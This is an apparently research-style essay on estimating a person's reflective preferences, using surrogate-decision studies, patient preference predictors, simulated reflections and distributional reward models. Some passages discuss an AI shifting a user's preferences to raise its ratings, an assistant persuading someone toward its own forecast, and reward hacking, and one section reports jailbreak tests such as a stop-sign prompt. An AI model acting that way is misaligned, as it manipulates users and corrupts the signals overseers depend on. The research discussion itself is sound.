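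*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who decide for patients who can't, and found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences with 68% accuracy. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already talked about treatment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers can't find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so the studies asked patients about imaginary situations, such as being in a coma after a stroke, and asked surrogates to guess their answers.

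The evidence on whether talking beforehand helps is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates predicted more accurately if they had discussed the patient's wishes or heard the patient discuss them. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such talks only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. A long conversation could likewise make an assistant more confident about Mara without making it more accurate.

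Raw percentages can also look better than they are. A study of stroke treatment, which is also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug, and surrogates were right 96% of the time. However, 97.5% of the patients said yes, and so did 97.5% of the surrogates. People answering at random at those rates would agree about 95.1% of the time. The *kappa* statistic allows for this by comparing the agreement above chance with the most there could have been:

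kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the study's four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, even though surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. They mostly knew what patients in general want, but very little about how their own relative differed.

### What do patient preference predictors add?

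If surrogates mostly know what people in general want, a statistical model might do as well. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed such a model in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes. They would survey many people about imaginary treatment decisions, then predict a patient's wishes from traits such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a working version, built with data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped with up to 70.6% accuracy. It did better than the participants' own partners, but its accuracy was not much higher than the 68% in the older studies.

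Critics objected that deciding for patients on the basis of demographics fails to respect them as individuals, so *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing and other personal records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, partly by citing a study as showing that simulations of individuals were about 85% accurate. This overstates the result, which comes from the earlier version of the work by Park and colleagues. As *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again, so well under 85% of the simulated answers were right.

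Early results for personalized predictors are promising but hard to interpret. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and a first prototype. As in the stroke study, how impressive that is depends on how often participants agreed with one another. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, its score rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In a later abstract, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution that results of around 70% came from data in which people's preferences were very similar, so it remains unclear how well the models work for people whose preferences differ.

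A personalized predictor could help when a patient has left only indirect evidence of what they would want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that a predictor adds nothing where the evidence is clear and has nothing to work with where there is none, but many cases fall between those two. The simulations by Park and colleagues often inferred answers that people had never stated, such as that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. A patient's emails might contain hundreds of small clues like this, and no relative would have time to read them all.

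Some of the remaining error comes from patients changing their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, and in 10 of them at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Studies that asked more often found more change. Some wishes are also steadier than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, the importance of living longer stayed the same for 61% of frail older people, and the importance of being comfortable for 86%. A good estimate should therefore give a wider range for some of a person's values than for others, rather than a single accuracy figure that obscures the difference.

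### Sampling a spread of reflections

If a predictor gives Mara a 60% chance of turning down the job, the assistant can't tell from that number where the uncertainty comes from. The assistant could find out more by simulating her reflection many times and varying the conditions that may change her answer.

The assistant would first list the facts it doesn't know, such as how ill Mara's father is, and give each possibility a probability. For each simulated reflection, it would draw one version of these facts, shuffle the order in which the simulated Mara hears the arguments and talks to her family and friends, and pick an idealization procedure. The procedure might be an evening with a list of pros and cons, a week of talks with her family, or imagining an ordinary Tuesday in each life. A language model with Mara's emails as background would then reason through the decision as her, and give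 a conclusion and the main reason for it. After several hundred runs, the assistant would group the results by reason as well as by conclusion, because staying to be near family and staying out of duty to her father are different reflective answers.

The answers then need weights. The facts already have probabilities, and the assistant can treat the different orders as equally likely unless it knows better. The weight on a procedure expresses how far that way of thinking should speak for Mara, which isn't a forecast of anything. Suppose the simulated Mara takes the job in 70% of the runs with a list of pros and cons, 20% of the runs with family talks, and 50% of the runs where she imagines each life. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the overall chance that she would want to go is

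0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.51.

If Mara cares more about her family's views and the weights become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the chance falls to 0.36. More simulations wouldn't show which weights are right, so the assistant should keep both figures.

The assistant can also hold one condition fixed and see how the range changes. If fixing the father's prognosis brings the answers close together, most of the spread is reducible uncertainty, which a phone call to the hospital might remove. If the answers stay just as scattered, learning the prognosis won't help much.

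Much of this is untested. The studies above compare simulations with answers people actually gave, while the assistant needs to predict the conclusions of reflection that may never take place. It would have to assume that a simulated Mara changes her mind for the same reasons as the real one, and about as easily. The weights on procedures are even harder to test, because it isn't clear what observation could show that one was wrong.

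### When all the samples agree

Suppose 930 out of 1,000 simulated Maras turn down the job. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary if the assistant ran another 1,000, is

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) ≈ 0.008,

or less than one percentage point. That looks very precise, but it only tells us how well the assistant has measured what this model tends to produce. The same model wrote all 1,000 Maras. If its training left it with a strong assumption that daughters stay with sick fathers, nearly all of them will share it, and running 10,000 more will make the assistant more confident in the same mistake.

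*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared people's and language models' choices of which patient should receive a donated kidney. It found that repeated samples from one model did not vary the way people's choices did. Showing a model 20 of one person's choices also didn't reliably help it predict the person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices got 76% to 82% right, so the examples did contain enough information for prediction.

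Detailed information about a person seems to reduce this problem but not remove it. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with a generic one that was given no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. Mara's assistant could run the same check. If a simulation given no information about Mara also turns down the job 93% of the time, the assistant has learned very little about her in particular.

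It can't fix the problem just by widening the range, either, because some known errors may make the range too narrow and others may make it too wide. Even with interviews and surveys, the standard deviation of simulated answers across people was only 87% of the real one, which suggests real ranges are wider. But in five psychology experiments, the effects were typically about five times as large in the simulations as in people. If simulated Maras overreact in the same way to whoever phones first, the order of events will seem to matter more than it does, and the simulated range will be too wide. Both results are about groups of people, so they are only weak evidence of what would happen with many simulations of one person.

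Using models from several developers would help reveal any one model's biases. Given only demographics, for instance, the older GPT-4o compressed the variation among people much less than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Disagreement between models is a good reason to doubt an estimate. But agreement is only weak support, because the models learn from much of the same text and may share the same assumptions about daughters and fathers.

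### What could an estimate be checked against?

The assistant can't check its estimate by asking an ideally informed Mara, because no such person exists. Earp and colleagues describe the same difficulty for incapacitated patients. They may have left no record of their wishes, and some never recover. Those who do may have changed so much that their answer is no longer a good guide to what they would have said before. Earp and colleagues conclude that we should compare methods with one another, since none can be certain. One way is to study people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would use a method to predict the patients' answers from earlier data, then compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover.

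The assistant can get more evidence about Mara, because it could ask her in a year whether she is glad about what happened. But her answer may be hard to interpret. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference had been weak or uncertain to begin with, as Mara's is about the job. She might be equally glad whether she went abroad or stayed, and her approval would then support two opposite predictions.

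Regret has a similar weakness, since Mara will only live one of the two lives. If she stays, she may regret turning down a job that she imagines as much nicer than it would have been. The assistant could still learn something from her regret if it concerned how she decided, for example if she wished she had spoken to her father first. That would be a reason to give more weight to procedures that include talking to him.

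Judgements after real deliberation seem the best test, because they come closest to what the assistant is trying to predict. Blair and colleagues cite deliberative polling, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinion. Researchers could do something similar with personal decisions by recording a simulation's forecast, hiding it from the person while they think for a few weeks, and then comparing it with their conclusion.

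One person's conclusion can't confirm or refute a range, though. If the assistant gives Mara a 70% chance of wanting to stay and she decides to go, the forecast may still have been good. With many people, researchers can check whether about 70% of those with a 70% forecast did want to stay. They can also use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where wanting to stay counts as 1 and not wanting to counts as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if Mara wants to stay and 0.49 if she doesn't, and lower scores are better. To test the effect of order, researchers could randomly assign people to hear the arguments in different sequences and see whether the simulations predict the size of the difference. These tests would cover reflection that lasted a few weeks. Using the forecasts to estimate what Mara would want after much longer thought requires assuming that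 the patterns still hold.

### Does helping someone reflect also steer them?

An assistant that offers Mara hypotheses about what she cares about may change what she cares about, and it might even have a reason to do so. A similar change seems to have happened to some of the participants judging respect.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an AI can change the preferences by which people judge it. In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Over three steps, an AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each given at the time, can get −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him raises the AI's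 score even over a single step, because he rates the exposure only after it has changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles the case where only the final opinion counts, because people rate a response after it has had the chance to persuade them.

This makes later endorsement dangerous to train on, even if it is useful evidence. The same goes for forecast accuracy. If developers reward an assistant for correctly predicting what Mara will conclude, and the assistant also talks to her while she decides, it can score well by persuading her to reach the conclusion it predicted.

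Judging by the person's original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, including one that privileges a single set, as Yudkowsky's proposal does. Each risked unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious to be much use. Their own strictest rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing passes. They also point out that we can't judge whether influence is bad from the numbers alone. If the AI were persuading Bob to take up running, which he hated at first and then loved, the numbers could be the same and most of us would be pleased for him.

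Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable and often good, so a standard that drives the AI towards doing nothing is the wrong one. They propose letting an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It should avoid causing lasting conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values. The person should still endorse the course of events at the end. The AI should also limit how far and how fast it shifts their preferences, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

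The endorsement requirement has the same weakness as judging by Bob's final opinion, so the limit on influence is important. To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's average preferences with the AI to their average preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They cap both the change at any one step and the total over time. But large changes in preferences can leave the average the same. Suppose that Mara, left alone, would be evenly torn between going and staying. If an assistant would make her certain she should go in half of their possible conversations and certain she should stay in the other half, her average preference would be unchanged, even though each conversation would greatly change what she prefers. Comparing the whole spread of preferences instead of the average would reveal this.

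The limit on inner conflict could also backfire. An assistant could reduce Mara's conflict by weakening her attachment to her father, and that attachment may be what she would want to keep. Kanwal and Tran present the five limits as one possible set and leave open how to measure each one, how strict to make them and what baseline to use. They suggest that the right comparison for a student might be a human tutor. For Mara it might be a sensible friend, who would also influence her.

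That comparison answers part of the objection, since we don't usually think people should avoid their friends when making a big decision. But a friend doesn't advise millions of people at once, and no company has trained her on what makes people approve of her advice. Researchers could measure the difference by randomly assigning people to reflect with an AI, with a friend or with a plain list of questions, and comparing the views they reach. In the meantime, Mara's assistant can ask her to write down her view before it suggests anything, and keep a record of its suggestions. If her view changes, she can use the record to judge whether she learned something or was just worn down.

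## What does the variance in a reward model measure?

A reward model already estimates numerically what people want, so it is a natural place to look for a measure of doubt. If Mara's assistant had a *distributional reward model*, the model would give each possible reply to the job offer a distribution of scores instead of one score. That distribution can be wide because people disagree, because one person judges differently from day to day, or because the model has learned from too few examples, so width alone doesn't show that the assistant doesn't know what Mara wants. The usual training data don't even determine how wide the distribution should be.

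### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed models of this kind to deal with *hidden context*, anything that affects people's judgements but is not shown to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company behind it asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Richer students benefit slightly, while poorer students may never find out how they could afford college. Family income explains much of the disagreement, but the reward model is given only the question and the replies.

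When developers pool judgements from many people, the identity of each person is hidden context. The instructions are too, if some people judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. A single person's judgements can also have hidden context. Mara might rate the same reply differently after talking to her father than after talking to a former colleague. If the reward model's input doesn't include whom she talked to, her ratings would look contradictory.

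### How an ordinary reward model settles disagreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks options by *Borda count*, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people would choose it over the other options. The name comes from a voting rule, which philosophers have also proposed for handling moral uncertainty.

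This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit. Suppose 80% of the students are richer and each loses 1 point by reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant then gives an average gain of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, but only 20% of students would choose the reply that mentions it. If there are just two replies, the reward model fits that figure by scoring the one with the grant about 1.4 lower than the other, and collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

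A better training method wouldn't solve this either. If the poorer students gained 2 points instead of 20, they would still make the same choices, but the average would be 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, and leaving out the grant would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also found conditions under which ordinary training does recover it, mainly that hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition because the grant matters far more to some students than to others.

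Borda counts also depend on which other options people compared. Suppose Mara is in a career mood 60% of the time, when she ranks accepting the job first, asking for more time second, and ignoring the email last. In her family mood, she ranks asking for more time first, ignoring the email second, and accepting last. She would choose accepting over asking for more time in 60% of comparisons between the two. But accepting wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while asking for more time wins 70%, because it always beats ignoring the email. The reward model would therefore rank asking for more time first. That may well be sensible here, but if the developers had left out the option of ignoring the email, accepting would have come first.

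Ignoring how strongly people feel has some merit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings, so nobody can dominate the result by having extreme preferences. They note that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the Pell Grant case, a minority's strong preference deserved more weight, but comparisons alone aren't enough to distinguish that case from one where such a preference didn't.

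### Giving each option a distribution

The simpler of the two distributional models proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each option a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean is μ and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is σ. The probability that a person chooses option a over option b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

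Suppose the means of a and b are 1 and 0, and both standard deviations are 1. The model then gives a 76% chance that the person chooses a. The loss is 0.27 if they choose a and 1.43 if they choose b. Raising b's standard deviation to 3 lowers the chance of a to 62% and changes the losses to 0.47 and 0.98. The wider distribution increases the loss when people choose the option with the higher predicted probability, but reduces it by more when they choose the other. If people often choose the less probable option when b is one of the two, training will tend to widen b's distribution.

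The other model is *categorical*. It assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, so its distribution can have two peaks. This could matter if half of Mara's reflective answers give the job +3 and half give it −3. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is highest at 0, the score for indifference, even though none of her reflective answers is 0.

In both models, the variance is meant to represent hidden context and not a shortage of data. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it would not necessarily shrink to zero even with unlimited comparisons. To estimate how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, they calculate

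r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance of the options).

If the means of different replies have a variance of 4, and the variance for each reply averages 1, then r² is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the share of the variation that the model attributes to hidden context.

They first tried the method on an artificial problem, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their number. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability, so they were still worth their number on average. The ordinary reward model followed the Borda counts, which are much lower for these risky options than for the safe ones just below 0.8. The distributional model correctly gave the risky options wide distributions.

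They then used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had compared chatbot replies. Half the comparisons were about which reply was more helpful and honest, and half about which was less harmful. The researchers did not give the reward model the criterion for each comparison. With the bell-curve model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 on the mixed data, which revealed the missing criterion without anyone labelling it.

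The categorical model showed the same pattern with lower r² values: 0.41 on the mixed data, 0.63 on helpfulness and 0.53 on harmlessness. An r² of 0.53 could therefore come from mixed data or single-criterion data, depending on the model. The measure is useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of model, but a single value is hard to interpret.

### Choosing by the worst plausible score

In *risk-averse optimization*, developers can use a distribution to avoid options that might be very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each reply by its 0.01 quantile, the value that its score has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a bell curve, this is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose a helpful but dangerous reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The dangerous reply's 0.01 quantile is about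 −2.7 and the refusal's is about −0.2, so a risk-averse system would choose the refusal despite its lower mean.

They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which of two replies to an ordinary request was more helpful.

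| Reward model | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, mixed data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mixed data, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, mixed data, using the 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mixed data, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
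| Categorical, mixed data, using the 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model preferred jailbroken answers 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model trained on the same mixed data, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The improvement came entirely from using the quantile. With the means instead, both distributional models preferred jailbroken answers more often than the ordinary model did.

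The ordinary model trained only on harmlessness data did much better on jailbreaks, at 3.7%, though it was useless for judging helpfulness. If developers know which criterion people used, they could train a separate model for each criterion and combine the models explicitly. The distributional approach is for cases where nobody recorded the criterion. These results cover only how reward models score prepared answers, not how a chatbot trained with those scores would behave.

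Mara's assistant should be careful about copying this rule. Judging each option by its 0.01 quantile gives a lot of influence to the 1% of possible reflective answers in which it scores lowest. That may be reasonable for a response that helps someone commit a crime. It is less obviously reasonable for a job offer, where accepting and declining could both look terrible to some version of her.

### What do people disagree about?

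Even when the variance comes from disagreement, the disagreement may have little to do with what someone would want on reflection. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot replies. Their preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these cases that the researchers examined by hand, over 75% of the disagreements involved things like the length or complexity of the replies, or a request that people could reasonably read in different ways. Errors in the replies played a part in 14% of the sampled cases in one dataset and 24% in the other.

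In one example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and people disagree about whether they prefer a 356-word reply or a 53-word one. A reward model trained on such judgements could assign high variance to a reply about Mara's job offer because the reply contains a bulleted list. If the assistant then asked Mara whether she was sure about moving abroad, it would be responding to other people's disagreement about formatting.

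Ordinary reward models do badly even at detecting disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that these models scored the preferred reply above the other by a similar margin whether people agreed or not. Their distributional models were better at identifying the pairs people disagreed on, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of disagreement gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen case of agreement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, so an improvement of 0.16 is substantial.

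### Why comparisons can't fix the variance

A more basic problem with treating the variance as a measurement is that pairwise comparisons can't determine it, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number scales the top and bottom of the fraction in the choice formula equally, so every prediction stays the same.

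For example, with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the fraction is 1 / √2 = 0.71, which gives a 76% chance of choosing the first option. With means of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, it is 10 / √200 = 0.71 again. The variances are 1 in the first model and 100 in the second, but no number of comparisons could show which model is right. As with ordinary reward models, adding a constant to every score also leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes. But the Bradley-Terry formula assumes a fixed amount of noise, which gives the differences between scores a unit that is lost when a model has to learn the amount of noise too.

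Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) ran into a similar limit in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* when they estimated simulated drivers' preferences between routes. Their method recovered the true distributions only up to a transformation that left the drivers' choices unchanged.

Fang and colleagues don't discuss when an AI should ask questions, but their proof implies that a rule to ask when the variance exceeds some threshold t has no fixed meaning unless something fixes the unit. If Mara's assistant used a threshold of 4, it would never ask with the first model above and always ask with the second, although the two models make identical predictions about what people choose.

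Some uses of the distribution don't depend on the unit. Multiplying every score by 10 also multiplies every quantile by 10, so the options keep the same order and the jailbreak results don't change. The value of r² also stays the same, because its numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 100. But a system that subtracts the variance from the mean could rank a different option first, because the mean grows by a factor of 10 and the variance by a factor of 100.

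The problem gets worse when the assistant has to compare different decisions. People nearly always compare two replies to the same request, so the algebra works just as well if the multiplier is 10 for every reply about Mara's job and 1 for every reply about her lunch. The assistant can't choose which decision to ask about by looking for the widest distribution, because nobody's choices have put the two decisions on the same scale. A neural network may still give them comparable variances because it tends to treat similar text similarly, but the data don't guarantee this.

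The categorical model doesn't solve the problem either. Its loss depends only on which of two scores is higher, so the even spacing between the scores is an assumption. Moving the top score from 10 to 1,000 would greatly increase many of the variances without changing any prediction.

Mara's worry about her father makes every possible reply seem worse to her by the same amount, so comparisons don't reveal it either. Both distributional models make this problem harder to notice because they treat the scores of two options as independent draws, when the same mood often affects both.

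### Two thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the unit by adding judgements of single replies. For each reply, someone says whether it passes a low threshold of quality and whether it passes a higher one. These extra judgements are called *anchors*. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, and a reply passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve with proportions q₁ and q₂ below them. Then

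σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A reply passes the first with probability 0.841 and the second with probability 0.5. The corresponding points are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so σ = 1 / 1 = 1 and μ = 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Another reply passes the first threshold with probability 0.691 and the second with probability 0.5. Its points are z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so σ = 1 / 0.5 = 2 and μ = 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. The replies have the same mean, but their variances are 1 and 4. Because the distance between the thresholds is now the unit, a rule like "ask when the variance exceeds 2" selects only the second reply.

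Fang and colleagues tested their model in a simulation where they knew the right answers, and it recovered both the means and the variances. They then trained it on four real datasets containing disagreements. Without anchors, the means and standard deviations it learned were strongly correlated, which suggests that it wasn't measuring two separate things. Anchors weakened the correlation. In one comparison, an anchored model was 80.4% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, while an ordinary model was 71.7% accurate. On a second test, the same anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Choosing replies by a low quantile also improved their average score from a separate reward model.

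It is less clear what the anchored variance measures in these experiments. The anchor labels came from existing reward models and from language models acting as judges. The researchers turned each judge's assessment of a reply into one score, then used two cutoffs to convert the scores into labels. A given reply therefore always had the same label, however much people might have disagreed about it. A probability of 0.691 could just mean that the judge's score was hard for the network to predict. To be more confident that anchors capture disagreement, researchers would need several people to answer both questions about the same reply.

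Mara's assistant could do something similar at the end of each simulated reflection by asking the simulated Mara whether she would be content with each option and whether she would be glad of it. The distance from "content" to "glad" would then be the unit. But this works only if each word means roughly the same thing in every simulation, and a Mara who has concluded that she must not leave her father may not be thinking about contentment at all.

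### When several reward models disagree

None of this shows whether the reward model has seen enough data. To estimate that, developers usually train an *ensemble*, which is several reward models that differ in their random starting values or training examples. If the models give a reply very different scores, there probably isn't enough data to determine how good it is. *RewardUQ* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of limited data and the variance in mean-and-variance models as noise in people's judgements.

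In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from different random seeds for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models in each combination were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. This disagreement is useful because it reveals uncertainty that the accuracy figures don't show. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both worked better than individual reward models.

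The same study found that the unit problem also affects ensembles. If one model adds 5 to all its scores for a request and another subtracts 5, taking the lowest or middle score across the ensemble is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than it seems. In one case, all the models gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which every member of the ensemble started from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving used a trained reward model to supply the judgements, so they knew the exact probability of each choice and could measure the ensemble's errors. The correlation between disagreement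 and error was never above 0.36. Collecting judgements on the replies on which the models disagreed most was no better than choosing replies at random.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more models may not help. If the errors of J models have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is as good as averaging

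J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth slightly less than 2.

They also prove that the scores inside an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every model gave 3 points too many to replies that put family first, the scores would be the same as if those replies really were 3 points better. To find the error, someone would have to check the scores against outside evidence, such as what people say after living with a decision. The thousand simulated Maras had the same weakness, because a single model wrote them all.

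### Can one number show both kinds of uncertainty?

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tried to capture disagreement and lack of data with one model. It gives each reply a bell curve and measures uncertainty by that curve's average overlap with the curves of many other replies, rather than directly by its standard deviation. The overlap runs from 0 for curves that share nothing to 1 for identical curves. Two curves with means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 have an overlap of 0.61. Doubling all four numbers leaves the overlap at 0.61, so the measure doesn't depend on the unit. However, a mediocre reply may overlap with many others simply because mediocre scores are common.

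The researchers tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately. To imitate conflicting judgements, they reversed a growing share of the choices in the training data. The model's uncertainty rose until half the choices were reversed and then fell, as it should, because the data become consistent again once nearly all the choices are reversed. To imitate a lack of knowledge, they gave the model mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text unlike its training data, and its uncertainty was higher than on ordinary chat. The two ensemble methods used for comparison showed neither pattern.

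This is a better result than the ensembles achieved, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The number rises in both cases, so a high value could mean that people disagree about this sort of reply or that the model has never seen anything like it. The cause may not matter much for Sun and colleagues, who wanted a penalty to stop a chatbot from exploiting unreliable scores. A chatbot trained with the penalty beat GPT-4o's replies in up to 54.7% of comparisons, against 49.1% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Using the standard deviation as the penalty worked less well. The cause matters more to Mara's assistant, because more examples would help if the model lacks data but would mostly confirm the disagreement if people disagree.

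Research on recognizing facial expressions has run into the same difficulty. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that no single number can separate faces that people find ambiguous from images unlike the training data. Its system uses a separate number for each, so that it can defer on ambiguous faces and reject unfamiliar images. The two numbers still overlap a good deal. Actual disagreement between people had a correlation of 0.66 with the number meant to capture ambiguity and 0.59 with the one meant to capture unfamiliarity.

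Some reward models also keep separate numbers for disagreement between people and for missing knowledge. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses a distribution of scores for the first and an ensemble of such models for the second. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), a system relies less on a reward when either an ensemble or a group of annotators disagrees about it. This reduced exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6%, but the experiments used only grid worlds and simulated robots, with synthetic annotators instead of people. Two numbers seem clearly better than one for deciding what to do next, but an ensemble still misses errors that its members share, and a variance learned from comparisons still has no fixed unit.

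### How much of Mara's spread would these variances capture?

If a distributional reward model learned from judgements Mara made in different moods, or with different facts in mind, its variance can partly reflect these reasons why her reflective answers differ. Machine-learning researchers often call this kind of uncertainty irreducible, because more data of the same kind wouldn't remove it. Uncertainty about the Pell Grant is different, because asking a student about their family's income would remove much of it. Disagreement within an ensemble mostly reflects a shortage of comparisons, and can be high even if Mara's wishes are clear.

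Neither variance includes uncertainty about which idealization procedure to use. The reward models described here learned from people's actual judgements, or from those of AI systems standing in for people, not from answers given after reflection. If everyone who compared the replies shared Fred's mistake about the diamond, the distributional model would give box A a narrow distribution and the members of an ensemble would probably agree, so the assistant would be most confident in the kind of case that reflection is supposed to correct.

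Researchers could train the same kinds of model on reflective answers, taken from simulations or from people who had spent weeks on a decision. They would need to record which procedure produced each answer, or the procedure would become another piece of hidden context. They would also need to keep each answer's scores for all the options together. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that a separate distribution for each option doesn't show which scores belong to the same person. They don't think this matters for choosing a single reply, but it does when choices build on one another.

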